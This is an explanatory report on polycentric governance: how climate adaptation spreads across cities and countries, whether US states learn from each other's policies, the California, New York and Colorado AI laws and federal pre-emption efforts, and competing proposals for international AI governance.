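Biesbroek and Lesnikowski reviewed research to see whether a polycentric system for adaptation was emerging. They looked for evidence of five features: local action, mutual adjustment, experiments, trust and overarching rules.

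Researchers have found plenty of local action on climate adaptation. Rotterdam, for example, experimented with public squares that hold rainwater during storms, and the idea spread to other places. Nine of the 28 European Union members had national adaptation strategies in 2009, and 21 had them by 2013. In 41 high-income countries, reported adaptation work increased by 84% between 2010 and 2014.

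Adaptation looks less common when researchers include places that have done nothing. In a survey of one city network, nearly three-quarters of 350 local governments said they were planning for adaptation. But when researchers looked for adaptation initiatives in more than 400 cities with over a million people each, they found no sign of any in 81% of them. The survey results come only from network members that responded, so they are weak evidence about cities in general. The 81% figure may be somewhat too high, because the researchers could have missed documents that were not online or not in one of the 13 languages they searched.

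Overarching rules were weak. Most required a procedure, such as writing a strategy, and did not set a level of protection. Few governments had rules for settling conflicts over adaptation, and there was too little research on trust to draw a conclusion. Biesbroek and Lesnikowski saw only "early signs" of a polycentric system, mostly in high-income countries. They also criticised the slogan that "adaptation is local", because some tasks, such as national flood defences, need a higher level of government.

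### Do city networks help?

City networks could reduce the inequality in expertise by offering members information, tools and contact with other cities. In *Transnational municipal networks and climate change adaptation*, Heikkinen, Karimo and colleagues (2020) compared 377 cities with at least a million people to test whether network members were further ahead in adaptation. They looked at three networks: C40, a group of very large cities that have to apply to join; ICLEI, founded in 1990 and open to any city that pays the fee; and the Global Covenant of Mayors, which has more than 9,000 members.

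Their planning scores and the 81% figure came from the same online search in early 2014. A city received one point for each of eight features, such as using climate projections, consulting residents and monitoring results, and the average score was only 1.58.

| Networks joined before 2014 | Cities | Average planning score (0–8) | Average GDP per head of the cities' countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 261 | 0.89 | $18,800 |
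| One | 85 | 2.21 | $29,200 |
| Two | 28 | 5.21 | $34,900 |
| Three | 3 | 4.33 | $43,000 |

Members also tended to be in richer countries, which could explain their higher scores. Heikkinen and colleagues therefore used a statistical model that accounted for national income, continent, population and national climate rules. They analysed whether a city had started planning separately from how far it had got. Compared with cities in no network, the odds of not having started were about half as high for cities in one network and about 92% lower for cities in two. Among cities that had started, those in two networks scored about 39% higher than those in none, but those in one network showed no clear difference.

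Cities may join networks because they are already planning, which could explain why members score higher. If that were the whole explanation, cities that joined in 2014 or later, after the scores were collected, should already have been ahead in 2014. Heikkinen and colleagues found that they were not, once the model accounted for their other characteristics. Cities that joined C40 later had averaged 1.69, compared with 4.09 for the early members and 1.14 for cities that never joined.

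This check makes the networks' influence more plausible but does not prove it. The most committed cities may have joined first. The Global Covenant grew so quickly, from 23 of these cities to 150, that its later members were probably different from its early ones. Researchers would need to score the same cities before and after they joined, as Heikkinen and colleagues recommend.

The scores also measure what cities wrote in planning documents, which is closest to a change of rules. They do not measure whether cities built drains or planted trees. Earlier research found that C40 members' climate plans were remarkably similar despite the cities' different circumstances, so the plans may also share mistakes.

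### European plans and national mandates

Cities in Europe have more plans, and researchers have examined them in more detail. In *Quality of urban climate adaptation plans over time*, Reckien, Buzasi and colleagues (2023) studied 327 large and medium-sized cities in the European Union and the United Kingdom, of which 167 (51%) had an adaptation plan by early 2020. They scored each plan out of 100 for its evidence, goals, measures, arrangements for carrying it out, monitoring and public participation. They also checked whether the parts were consistent, for instance whether a plan that named elderly people as vulnerable to heat included measures to protect them.

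The plans' average score was 34. Plans improved by about 1.3 points a year between 2005 and 2020, which Reckien and colleagues attribute partly to cities learning from one another. National guidelines could have produced the same trend, and the study did not separate the two explanations.

| Part of the plan | Average share of available points |
|---|---|
| Measures | 51% |
| Goals | 50% |
| Arrangements for carrying out the plan | 46% |
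| Monitoring and evaluation | 20% |
| Public participation | 17% |

Two-thirds of the plans mentioned risks to vulnerable groups, but only 44% included measures for them, and 5% involved them in writing the plan.

National mandates may help, but the evidence is mostly descriptive. Of the 167 cities with plans, 53 had written theirs under a law that required one, in Denmark, France, Ireland and the UK. Galway, Dublin and Waterford were among the best scorers, which Reckien and colleagues credit partly to the Irish government, because it specified what plans had to contain. Yet without such laws, Sofia also scored near the top and Poland had as many plans as France. Belfast scored lowest, although the UK had a mandate. Reckien and colleagues did not test whether plans written under a mandate were better on average.

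Heikkinen and colleagues' worldwide study of large cities gives some support to the idea that national governments can get cities started on adaptation planning. Cities were much more likely to have begun planning where the national government had issued a strategy or guidance, even if it was not binding, though governments that issue guidance may differ from others in other ways too. Among cities that had begun, those with national guidance did not score higher. Only five of the 80 countries in the study had adaptation laws before 2014, too few to show whether such laws had an effect.

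In a newer study, *Unveiling patterns in the quality and consistency of climate adaptation plans*, Pietrapertosa, Reckien and colleagues found no significant link between the quality of Global Covenant members' plans and either city size or national context. They suggest that the network's standard support can make up for some differences between cities by helping those with less capacity. But good plans were still rare, and scores for evidence and monitoring had fallen over time.

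### More plans than money

By 2025, 172 of 197 countries had a national adaptation plan, strategy or policy, according to IISD, a research institute that summarised the UN Environment Programme's 2025 report on adaptation. Thirty-six of these countries needed to update theirs, and only four countries had not started one. Central Asia Climate Portal's *Adaptation Gap Report 2025* puts the number of completed adaptation actions reported by countries at more than 1,600, mostly in biodiversity, farming, water and infrastructure. This count is evidence of adaptive action, but it gives a small irrigation scheme the same weight as a national flood defence.

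Adaptation funding has grown much more slowly. The UN Environment Programme's 2026 report estimates that developing countries will need about $305 billion a year by 2035. Developed countries provided $28.2 billion to $31.7 billion in 2024, roughly a tenth of that amount (allAfrica, 2026). International public funding had risen by only $1 billion in a year. At a UN conference in 2025, governments called for tripling adaptation finance by 2035, but Global Issues' *‘The world is not ready’* (2026) reports that even this would cover at most 29% of the need.

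Carbon Brief's *Five charts which explain the gap in finance for climate adaptation* reported in 2025 that developed countries were on course to miss an earlier promise to double adaptation finance by that year.

Some new centres have begun to contribute adaptation finance. Funding from one developing country to another, including money through development banks, rose from $3.8 billion in 2019 to $9.6 billion in 2024, according to Xinhua's *UNEP urges increase in adaptation financing as climate risks intensify* (2026). This makes the system less dependent on a few rich donors, but the increase is still small compared with the need.

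The shortage of money limits what polycentric governance can achieve in adaptation. A poor coastal city may have full authority and a sound plan, and belong to two networks, but still be unable to pay for a sea wall.

### Who spreads the lessons?

Ostrom expected successful local policies to spread, but researchers know more about how this happens than how often. Kellner, Petrovics and Huitema (2024), in *Polycentric Climate Governance*, reviewed 28 studies published since 2015, all of them about emissions. Most of the national and local studies took place in Europe. Local initiatives spread when people shared practical knowledge, when energetic individuals promoted them and when networks connected places. But Kellner and colleagues found too little quantitative research to say how far they spread, or under what conditions.

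Cities have a reason to learn from one another's climate projects, but they also compete for investment in green industries, and this competition can hinder learning. Networks can also steer cities towards particular approaches. C40 works with philanthropic foundations and other partners that favour technical and market-based solutions, which narrows its members' freedom to design their own strategies.

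The review found that national governments matter a great deal in a polycentric system because they set targets, provide money, coordinate other bodies and penalise those that don't comply. When economic trouble or a change in political priorities slowed governments down, this could also hold back innovation by others.

Governments can learn from each other's adaptation policies only if someone finds out which ones worked. Schoenefeld (2023), in *Policy Evaluation in Polycentric Governance Systems*, argues that evaluation could supply this information if it explains the local conditions behind a result. A flood policy that succeeded in a rich city with strict building inspections may fail in a city with neither. However, evaluation is expensive, and a government that pays for it may gain less than others that read the findings. Free-riding is therefore a problem for evaluating storm drains,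 though it is only a weak one for building them.

Schoenefeld's book, *The Evaluation of Polycentric Climate Governance*, examines 618 evaluations of climate policy published between 1997 and 2014 in the European Union, Germany and the UK. Governments funded most of them, though other organisations produced some on their own initiative. The number of evaluations grew, but both kinds had shortcomings that limited what other governments could learn from them. The three jurisdictions were leaders in evaluation, so usable lessons were probably scarcer elsewhere.

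Adaptation seems to have the same weakness. European city plans scored only 20% for monitoring and evaluation. According to *Global progress on adaptation implementation* (Leiter, Njuguna and colleagues, 2025), national governments often fail to connect the risks they face with their actions and the results, and many do not report progress in carrying out their plans. American states allow a more direct test of whether governments copy successful policies, because they have shared a legal system and kept comparable records for decades.

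### The American withdrawals as a test of redundancy

The United States has recently tested how far states, cities and private organisations can stand in for a national government. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the country's second withdrawal from the 2015 Paris climate agreement, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. In January 2026 he also ordered withdrawal from the UN climate convention, which underlies the Paris Agreement, and from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science.

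Many states and cities said they would continue their climate policies. Three governors founded the U.S. Climate Alliance in 2017 in response to the first U.S. withdrawal from the Paris Agreement. In early 2025 it had 24 members, with about 55% of the U.S. population and 60% of the economy. The Alliance reported that its members had cut their net emissions by about 24% since 2005. Most of that reduction came before the second withdrawal, and federal laws and cheap natural gas contributed to it, so the figure is not evidence that the states replaced federal policy.

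Other organisations took over some federal tasks much more easily than others:

| Federal contribution | Who stepped in | How much they replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Dues to the UN climate secretariat, about $7.5 million for 2024 | Bloomberg Philanthropies and other American donors | They pledged to cover all of it |
| A public database of disasters costing at least $1 billion, which a federal agency stopped updating in 2025 | Climate Central, a research group | It revived the database within months |
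| Nominating American scientists to write IPCC reports | Universities and a scientific society | Nominations, but not the government's vote on the final summaries |
| $4 billion in unpaid pledges to the Green Climate Fund, which helps developing countries | No state or city | Almost nothing |
| A national emissions target under the Paris Agreement | States and cities with their own targets | Only within their borders, with no standing as parties to the treaty |

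Replacement worked best where the task was cheap and needed no legal authority. The UN dues were less than a five-hundredth of the unpaid pledges to the Green Climate Fund. Federal climate finance for developing countries exceeded $11 billion in 2024, and states have neither the budgets nor much political reason to provide that much. The Climate Alliance could therefore do little to replace American funds for the poor countries that relied on them.

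Within the United States, adaptation depended less on the treaties. Florida does not belong to the Alliance, but it has committed more than $1 billion to flood protection and similar projects since 2021. This fits the argument that adaptation brings local benefits, since a state can doubt the value of a climate treaty and still want to protect its own roads from flooding.

Local governments depend on federal money. In April 2025 the Federal Emergency Management Agency ended its main programme for protecting communities before disasters. The agency had selected nearly 2,000 projects to receive about $4.5 billion in grants under the programme. The states did not replace the money. About 20 of them sued, and in December 2025 a federal judge ruled that ending the programme was unlawful. The states were protected more by a court enforcing the overarching rules than by having another body that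 could fund the projects.

The federal government can also obstruct states that try to act in its place. New York passed a law in 2024 to collect $75 billion over 25 years from fossil fuel companies and spend it on adaptation. The Justice Department sued in May 2025 to block the law. In June, Congress and the president revoked the federal permission that California needed for its strict car emission rules, which 11 other states had adopted.

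Unlike the regulators in Elinor Ostrom's fishery example, American states share a federal budget, federal courts and federal limits on their powers. A change of government in Washington can therefore cut off money for adaptation in every state at once and make it harder for the states to replace it.

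## American states as policy laboratories, including their AI laws

American states depend on the federal government for money and permission, but they write many of their own laws on health, schools, crime and business. In 1932 the Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that required ice sellers to get a licence. Justice Louis Brandeis dissented, writing that a state could "serve as a laboratory" for new policies "without risk to the rest of the country".

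State policy experiments help the country adapt only if states run enough of them and other states copy the successes and avoid the failures. Researchers have good data on copying, but much less on whether the copied laws worked.

### Do states copy what works?

The best-known evidence that states learn from each other comes from the Children's Health Insurance Program. The federal government pays much of the cost of insuring children in low-income families, and each state designs its own programme. In *States as Policy Laboratories*, Volden (2006) studied changes to these programmes between 1998 and 2001 and found strong evidence that states were more likely to imitate successful programmes than failing ones. Evidence of success mattered most for changes that cut costs and for changes made by legislatures rather than agencies. States also tended to follow states with similar politics, populations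 and budgets, not simply their neighbours.

Imitation cannot be observed directly, so Volden inferred it. *Empirical Modeling of Policy Diffusion in Federal States* (Gilardi and Füglister 2008) explains the method. Volden compared the programmes of every pair of states in every year, looking at features such as who could join and how long families had to wait. If one state adopted a feature that the other already had the year before, he counted this as imitation.

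A state acting on its own can look like an imitator. Suppose ten states adopt the same law in ten different years, and none of them pays attention to the others. In each of the 45 pairs, the later state seems to have imitated the earlier one. Boehmke (2009), in *Policy Emulation or Policy Convergence?*, showed that the usual version of this pairwise method tends to severely overstate copying for this reason. If well-run states both moved early and had good results, the error could also make success look more influential than it was. In the model that Volden, Ting and Carpenter (2008) present in *A Formal Model of Learning and Policy Diffusion*, governments that learn only from their own experience produce many of the patterns that scholars had taken as proof of learning from others.

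Experiments avoid this problem. In *Ideology, Learning, and Policy Diffusion*, Butler, Volden and colleagues (2017) described other cities' zoning and home foreclosure policies to American municipal officials and offered them the chance to learn more. Officials ideologically inclined against a policy were less interested, but their interest rose if the description stressed that the policy had worked or that members of their own party had adopted it. Evidence of success can therefore overcome some ideological resistance, although officials who want to learn more about a policy may still not adopt it.

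### Seventy years of state laws

In *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, DellaVigna and Kim (2025) collected 602 state policies from the 1950s to 2020, on subjects from abortion to taxes, and recorded when each of the 48 contiguous states adopted them. They then asked which earlier adopters best predicted the next adopter.

DellaVigna and Kim measured, for every state still without a law, whether similar states had adopted it more often than chance would suggest. The measure runs from −1 to +1. If 16 states have a law and five are among the 15 nearest states, the measure is about 0. If ten are, it is almost 1. They built the same measure for states with similar populations and economies, similar votes for president, and the same party in full control of the state government.

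| Kind of similarity | Earlier coefficient | Coefficient in the 2010s |
|---|---|---|
| Geography | 0.36 (1970s) | 0.42 |
| Population and economy | 0.23 (1980s) | 0.20 |
| Republican share of the presidential vote | 0.10 (1970s) | 0.48 |
| Same party in full control | No consistent effect before 2000 | 0.64 |

These coefficients describe changes in the logarithm of the odds, which are easier to understand when converted to probabilities. If a state has a 5% chance of adopting a law in a given year, a rise in the party-control measure from 0 to 1 brings that chance to about 9%. The same rise in the geography measure brings it to about 7%.

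Party control has thus become the best predictor of which state will follow. One possible explanation is that voters in Republican and Democratic states now differ more in what they want. DellaVigna and Kim checked this by adding survey data on voters' policy views and figures on migration between states to their model. The coefficient on presidential votes fell from 0.41 to 0.29, but the coefficient on party control fell only from 0.58 to 0.55. They also found that, from 1990 on, after one party won full control of a state, the yearly chance of adopting laws that suited that party rose by about two percentage points relative to laws that leaned the other way. They found no such effect between 1950 and 1989.

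States' decisions about Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, have become more partisan. When the programme began in 1966, 26 states joined within a year and nearly all within four, and a state's politics did not predict how early it joined. In the 2010s the federal government offered to pay the full cost of covering more people until 2017, and at least 90% from then on. Democratic states accepted and many Republican states refused, although a larger share of people in Republican states would have benefited.

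This evidence seriously weakens the laboratory theory but does not refute it, since party allies may pass on good evidence and a state may reasonably trust a report from a government that shares its aims. But DellaVigna and Kim also looked separately at policies that economists had found effective and ineffective, and party had become an important predictor of adoption for both. They had no measure of effectiveness for most of the 602 policies, so they could not say how much it matters in general. Their data record changes in rules, which can spread to 20 states without anyone knowing whether they helped.

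### Why a state may wait for its neighbour

States may also run too few trials. Rose-Ackerman's *Risk Taking and Reelection* (1980) examines the incentives of politicians who want to stay in office. Waiting is often safer for a governor's career, because a governor who tries something new takes the blame if it fails, and if it succeeds, governors elsewhere can copy it without having taken the risk.

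A simplified version of a model from *Experimentation in Federal Systems* (Callander and Harstad, 2013) shows how this free-riding works. Two identical states can each try a new policy at a cost of 0.3. Each trial independently has a 50% chance of success, and a successful policy is worth 1 to any state that uses it. Once the results are in, either state can copy the other for free.

| | State B runs a trial | State B waits |
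|---|---|---|
| State A runs a trial | A gets 0.45, B gets 0.45 | A gets 0.20, B gets 0.50 |
| State A waits | A gets 0.50, B gets 0.20 | Both get 0 |

If both states run a trial, at least one succeeds 75% of the time, so each expects 0.75 − 0.3 = 0.45 after the cost of its own trial. Their total of 0.90 is the highest possible. But a state that expects its neighbour to run a trial does better by waiting, because it can expect 0.50 at no cost. At most one state then runs a trial, and if each counts on the other, neither does.

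The waste grows with the number of states. With ten identical states, a second trial still adds only 0.25 to the expected gain of the state that runs it, which is less than its cost of 0.3, so no state runs it. Yet it would add 0.25 for each of the ten states, or 2.5 in total, more than eight times its cost.

In Callander and Harstad's model, states may also run the wrong kinds of trial. States differ in what they want, so a copied policy may fit badly. In the example above, if poor fit makes a neighbour's policy worth 0.2 less to the copier, waiting is no longer better than trying. Each state therefore has a reason to make its policy less attractive to its neighbour, so that the neighbour will run its own trial. Callander and Harstad show that, for this reason, moderately similar states may choose policies more extreme than either wants. Both would be better off if they could agree not to.

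Their remedy is a central government that leaves states free at first and later imposes one policy on everybody. States therefore compete to have their policy chosen. This can encourage more trials and more moderate ones, although some states end up with a policy that suits them less well. The threat of a single rule raises the incentive to experiment only if a trial is more likely to fail than to succeed. If success is likely, a state may hold back because it could have to give up a policy that works. In an article from Stanford Graduate School of Business (2015), Callander argued that this kind of federal guidance would help the laboratories without usurping the states' power.

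Other theorists disagree about whether a central government would experiment more than the states. Strumpf (2002), in *Does Government Decentralization Increase Policy Innovation?*, concluded that a central government would experiment more only if results in one place are a good guide to results in another. Cai and Treisman (2007), in *Political decentralization and policy experimentation*, argued that electoral incentives usually produce too few experiments in a decentralised system and too many in a centralised one. Wiseman and Owen, in *Federal Laboratories of Democracy*, object to treating every state law as an experiment. They distinguish policies by how rigorously governments design them as tests, for instance by controlling for other causes.

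These are all models or legal arguments, and in practice states do pass new laws. If cost were the main obstacle, large or rich states should innovate more often, but DellaVigna and Kim found no evidence that they do. This evidence is limited, because no one can count the policy trials that never took place.

### California and New York write similar laws

AI law is a current example of states acting as policy laboratories. Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, but 38 states enacted about 100 AI measures in 2025, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures.

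California's main law on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, was a second attempt. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill, SB 1047, that would have required developers to test large models for catastrophic risks and to be able to shut them down. He then asked a group of experts for advice. The bill he signed in September 2025, SB 53, relies mainly on disclosure. It covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

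New York's legislature passed its own frontier AI bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that dropped this ban and brought the bill much closer to California's law, and signed it in December.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
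| Main duty of large developers | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish safety protocols and follow them |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

This is a clear case of policy diffusion, since Hochul presented the law as building on California's framework. It also fits the findings of DellaVigna and Kim, who simulated the spread of a hypothetical Californian law. Under the diffusion patterns of the 1990s, the hypothetical law spread mostly to other western states. Under those of the 2010s, it spread to politically similar states in the Northeast and on the West Coast, while Utah and Arizona became less likely to adopt it. California and New York are on opposite coasts, but Democrats controlled both governments.

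Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act before California's law had taken effect, so nobody could have known whether the rules New York was copying worked. New York could still learn from California what a large state's governor would sign and what developers would tolerate, and matching rules also save developers money. The two states' different reporting deadlines may allow a useful comparison, if both publish the reports they receive.

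### Colorado goes first and changes its mind

Colorado took the risk of acting early with its 2024 AI Act, which covered systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. The act required developers and businesses using these systems to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" and to assess the systems' likely effects. Governor Jared Polis signed it with open reservations and asked legislators to improve it before it took effect.

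Colorado first moved the starting date of its AI Act from February to the end of June 2026. Then, on 14 May 2026, the state repealed the act and replaced it with SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 (LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026)). According to PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026), the new version focuses less on the technology and more on how its use affects people.

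Other states had already reacted to Colorado's original act. An early Texas bill resembled it, but the law Texas enacted in June 2025 prohibits AI systems developed or used with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and an unequal effect on different groups is not enough to prove a violation. Virginia's legislature passed a bill similar to Colorado's, but the governor vetoed it. Connecticut has taken up a different problem by requiring employers, since October 2026, to disclose in mass layoff notices whether AI played a part, as Mills (2026) reports in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*.

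Colorado's experience seems similar to the example of the two states. Colorado spent two years drafting, lobbying and redrafting, and others could use the lessons without repeating that work. It also corrected its own rules, as defenders of state experiments hope states will. But because the first act never took effect, the lessons were about politics and wording, and nobody learned whether the act would have reduced discrimination or what it would have cost. So far, all the evidence from these states concerns changes to rules and includes no measured effect on safety or fairness.

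### Washington tries to stop the states

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove that provision. Later that year, supporters of federal pre-emption (federal law overriding state law) tried and failed to attach a similar measure to a defence bill.

President Trump then issued an executive order on 11 December 2025, directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list state AI laws it considered too burdensome. States with listed laws could lose some federal broadband money. In the order, he also criticised Colorado's act by name and asked for a legislative proposal for Congress.

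A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order. Pre-emption requires an act of Congress or powers that Congress has given an agency, and courts can strike down state laws that violate the Constitution. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal attempt at pre-emption since the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). In July 2026 the administration tried again with a proposal that singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had already repealed (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

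Courts had given neither side a decisive victory by December 2026. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued over Colorado's original act in April. Mills reported in October that enforcement was on hold, although the state's attorney general was still preparing rules for the new act. In July xAI also sued Minnesota over a law against AI tools that create fake nude images of people. The company argued that the law, which carries penalties of $500,000 per violation, restricts free speech. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* records that a federal judge refused to block the law in September, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. The company appealed. The ruling leaves largely open how far states may regulate AI.

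In June 2026, two members of Congress, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, published a draft bill that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years (GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026). A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

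*The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article in the news outlet Transformer, reported that as of early December none of the three major frontier AI proposals in Congress would override stronger state laws. None of the three has become law. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

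### One national rule or a national minimum

Supporters of a single national rule point out that a developer usually trains a model once and sells it everywhere. If California demands a change to the model, people in Texas, who have no vote in California, get the changed model too. This is an externality, and Congress exists partly to settle such conflicts. A federal agency can also hire scarce specialists and use classified information about weapons, which a state agency would struggle to do. And if a safety test works in one state, it will almost certainly work in the others, so by Strumpf's reasoning a central government is well placed to run the experiment.

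They also argue that 50 sets of rules would raise transaction costs and protect large firms from small competitors. There is little measured evidence yet, because California's frontier law has applied for less than a year and the New York and Colorado laws have not started. A rough calculation suggests the frontier laws are affordable. Ten compliance staff at $300,000 each would cost $3 million a year, or 0.6% of revenue for a developer at the $500 million threshold. The argument is stronger for laws like Colorado's, which cover many ordinary businesses that use AI. Those firms would have to check their hiring software against each state's definition of discrimination.

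Defenders of a national minimum want Congress to set standards that every state must meet and any state may exceed. They point out that Congress has many veto points and AI changes quickly. If a single national rule proved too weak, a small group in the Senate could keep it that way for years while the states had no power to respond. A minimum would protect people in states that do nothing and keep state regulation as a backup if federal regulators fail or a new administration stops enforcing the law. It would also let states keep using alternatives that Congress could later adopt.

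Both sides worry about regulatory mistakes, but of opposite kinds. Elinor Ostrom's three independent regulators can illustrate both. Each might have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous product and a 10% chance of restricting a harmless one, with developers obeying the strictest of them nationwide. All three would then miss the danger only 0.1% of the time, but at least one would restrict the harmless product 27.1% of the time. As with the fisheries, the gain in safety would be smaller if the regulators relied on the same information. Extra regulators therefore make the most sense where missing a danger would be far worse than losing a product, which is more true of catastrophic risks from frontier models than of software for sorting job applications.

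Some arrangements fall between a single national rule and separate rules in every state. Until 2025, when California lost its federal permission to set its own car emissions rules, other states could copy those stricter rules but not write their own, so carmakers never faced more than two standards. Congress could treat frontier AI the same way, and California and New York have already made this easier by keeping their laws similar.

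The research on policy diffusion weakens the case for relying on the states alone, since good laws may not spread between states run by different parties. But it doesn't support banning state laws without replacing them. In Callander and Harstad's model, the central government improves outcomes by choosing among policies that states have tried, and a ban would end those trials before there was anything to choose from. As long as Congress has no binding standard for frontier safety, a federal minimum that states can exceed is less risky than a ceiling on what they can require. Congress could learn more from the states by requiring them to publish comparable records of incidents, enforcement and costs, which no state has much reason to pay for alone.

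## One international authority for AI or several

When American states and the federal government disagree about AI, Congress or the courts can settle the dispute. Countries have no such authority above them, yet people almost everywhere may use a model trained in one country. Some researchers therefore want governments to create a single authority for the most dangerous AI work. Others expect a network of separate bodies to adapt better to a technology that changes quickly.

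### Lessons from older treaties

Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, look for lessons in the history of trade, environmental and arms agreements. They treat centralisation as a matter of degree. Trade is highly centralised under the World Trade Organization, while hundreds of separate agreements cover the environment.

A central body has more political weight. WTO rules are so powerful that negotiators of environmental treaties avoid trade measures for fear of breaking them. Environmental agreements have no comparable central body and sometimes work against each other. The Montreal Protocol protected the ozone layer partly by encouraging industry to switch to HFCs, which are potent greenhouse gases, and governments took nearly three decades to agree on a correction.

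A central body also lowers transaction costs. Governments and campaign groups can attend one set of meetings instead of several, which matters most to those with little money. AI specialists are scarce, and one team can serve everybody.

But central bodies are slow to create. Negotiators took three years to write the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, and it took another eight to come into force. Cihon and colleagues also point out that 19 countries needed eight months to cut tariffs by 26% in 1947, while 125 parties needed 91 months to cut them by 38% in the round of talks that began in 1986. The later talks probably took longer partly because they also covered farming, services and patents.

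A central body can also be brittle, because lobbyists have only one institution to win over and an organisation built for stability may keep its rules after the problem has changed. Separate bodies provide redundancy, since they would all have to fail at once to do as much damage. However, powerful states and companies can afford to send people to every forum, so having many forums does not reliably prevent capture.

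The hardest problem for a central body is that strict rules keep countries out, but rules weak enough to attract every country achieve little. Negotiators of the Paris climate agreement limited its legal obligations so that the United States could join without a Senate vote, but the country later withdrew.

Forum shopping, which means taking an issue to whichever body is likely to give the desired answer, can help or hurt. Rich countries moved the rules on intellectual property from one international body to another despite developing countries' objections. Campaigners against landmines used the same tactic to leave a slow forum and win a ban.

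Cihon and colleagues concluded that a well-designed central body with a limited set of tasks could be beneficial, but that locking in a bad one could be worse than fragmentation. Until governments chose, they wanted researchers to monitor whether the existing bodies contradicted one another, worked together and filled gaps. Their examples show how each arrangement can go wrong, but not how often. They also conceded that the strength of bodies like the WTO may come only from American support, in which case copying their structure would not reproduce it.

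### A treaty to halt progress, or a network to coordinate rules

A recent draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute goes much further than Cihon and colleagues did. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Superintelligence is AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, and the institute's researchers expect it to be uncontrollable if developers build it any time soon. The United States and China would form an executive council, which other countries could join later. The council would stay small so that few parties had to agree before it could change the rules.

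The coalition would control four things:

- **Training.** It would ban training runs that use more than 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> would need approval and monitoring.
- **Chips.** It would track AI chips from the factory onwards. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility.
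- **Research.** It would prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify.
- **Outsiders.** It would restrict chip exports, impose sanctions and, if necessary, disrupt projects in countries that refused to take part.

The treaty's limit on training is one-hundredth of the threshold in California's frontier AI law, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, used about four times as much computing as the treaty would allow. The treaty would also limit research because, as *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explains, developers restricted only in their computing power could still make progress with better data and algorithms. But monitoring what scientists study is far more intrusive than counting chips.

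Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not exist. They also accept that it would give up useful technology and the American lead, risk leaking secrets to inspectors, and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They consider these drawbacks smaller than the risk of extinction.

Supporters of a network want something much looser than a single authority. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) points out that no central body has the capacity or authority to coordinate the world's AI rules. It cites Elinor Ostrom's work on water and fisheries to argue that governments, companies, campaign groups and international organisations may do better by working through overlapping arrangements. Such a network would make national rules compatible, for instance by helping countries recognise one another's standards, but would control very little directly.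 Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, similarly expects several centres to suit local needs and resist capture.

In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) propose a middle course modelled on federal constitutions. It would divide power among the public, governments, companies and the most influential AI systems, with each checking the others. Countries would coordinate on risks to human survival and decide most other matters themselves. However, Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues designed this for liberal democracies with market economies and leave other political systems to later research, so the plan does not yet cover China, which is a large gap in a plan for existential risks.

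These proposals differ partly because they address different dangers. Compatible standards would help a company that sells medical software in 20 countries, but they would not stop a government or company determined to build superintelligence. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) similarly argues that the governance of commercial AI is fairly well described as a set of overlapping institutions, while military and strategic AI is dividing into rival blocs.

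### What exists in December 2026

There are now many international AI initiatives, but few countries take part in most of them. The United Nations estimated in 2024 that only the seven members of the G7 had joined all seven of the most important initiatives, while a hundred other countries had joined none (Chesterman 2026, *Architecture Without an Architect?*).

| Arrangement | Who takes part | Legal force | Main task |
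|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 27 countries, and foreign companies that sell there | Binding | Regulates AI uses and general-purpose models |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Open to all UN members | None | Assess evidence and hold discussions |
| AI security institutes | Britain, the United States and mostly allied countries | Little or none outside their own countries | Test models and develop methods |
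| White House accord | American companies | Voluntary | Internal safety teams and outside audits |
| Manchester Compact | The G20, if it agrees | Undecided | Human control, openness and independent checks |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 founding countries | Founding treaty | Cooperation and wider access to AI |
| Chinese national rules | China | Binding | Security, online content and, in draft, exports |

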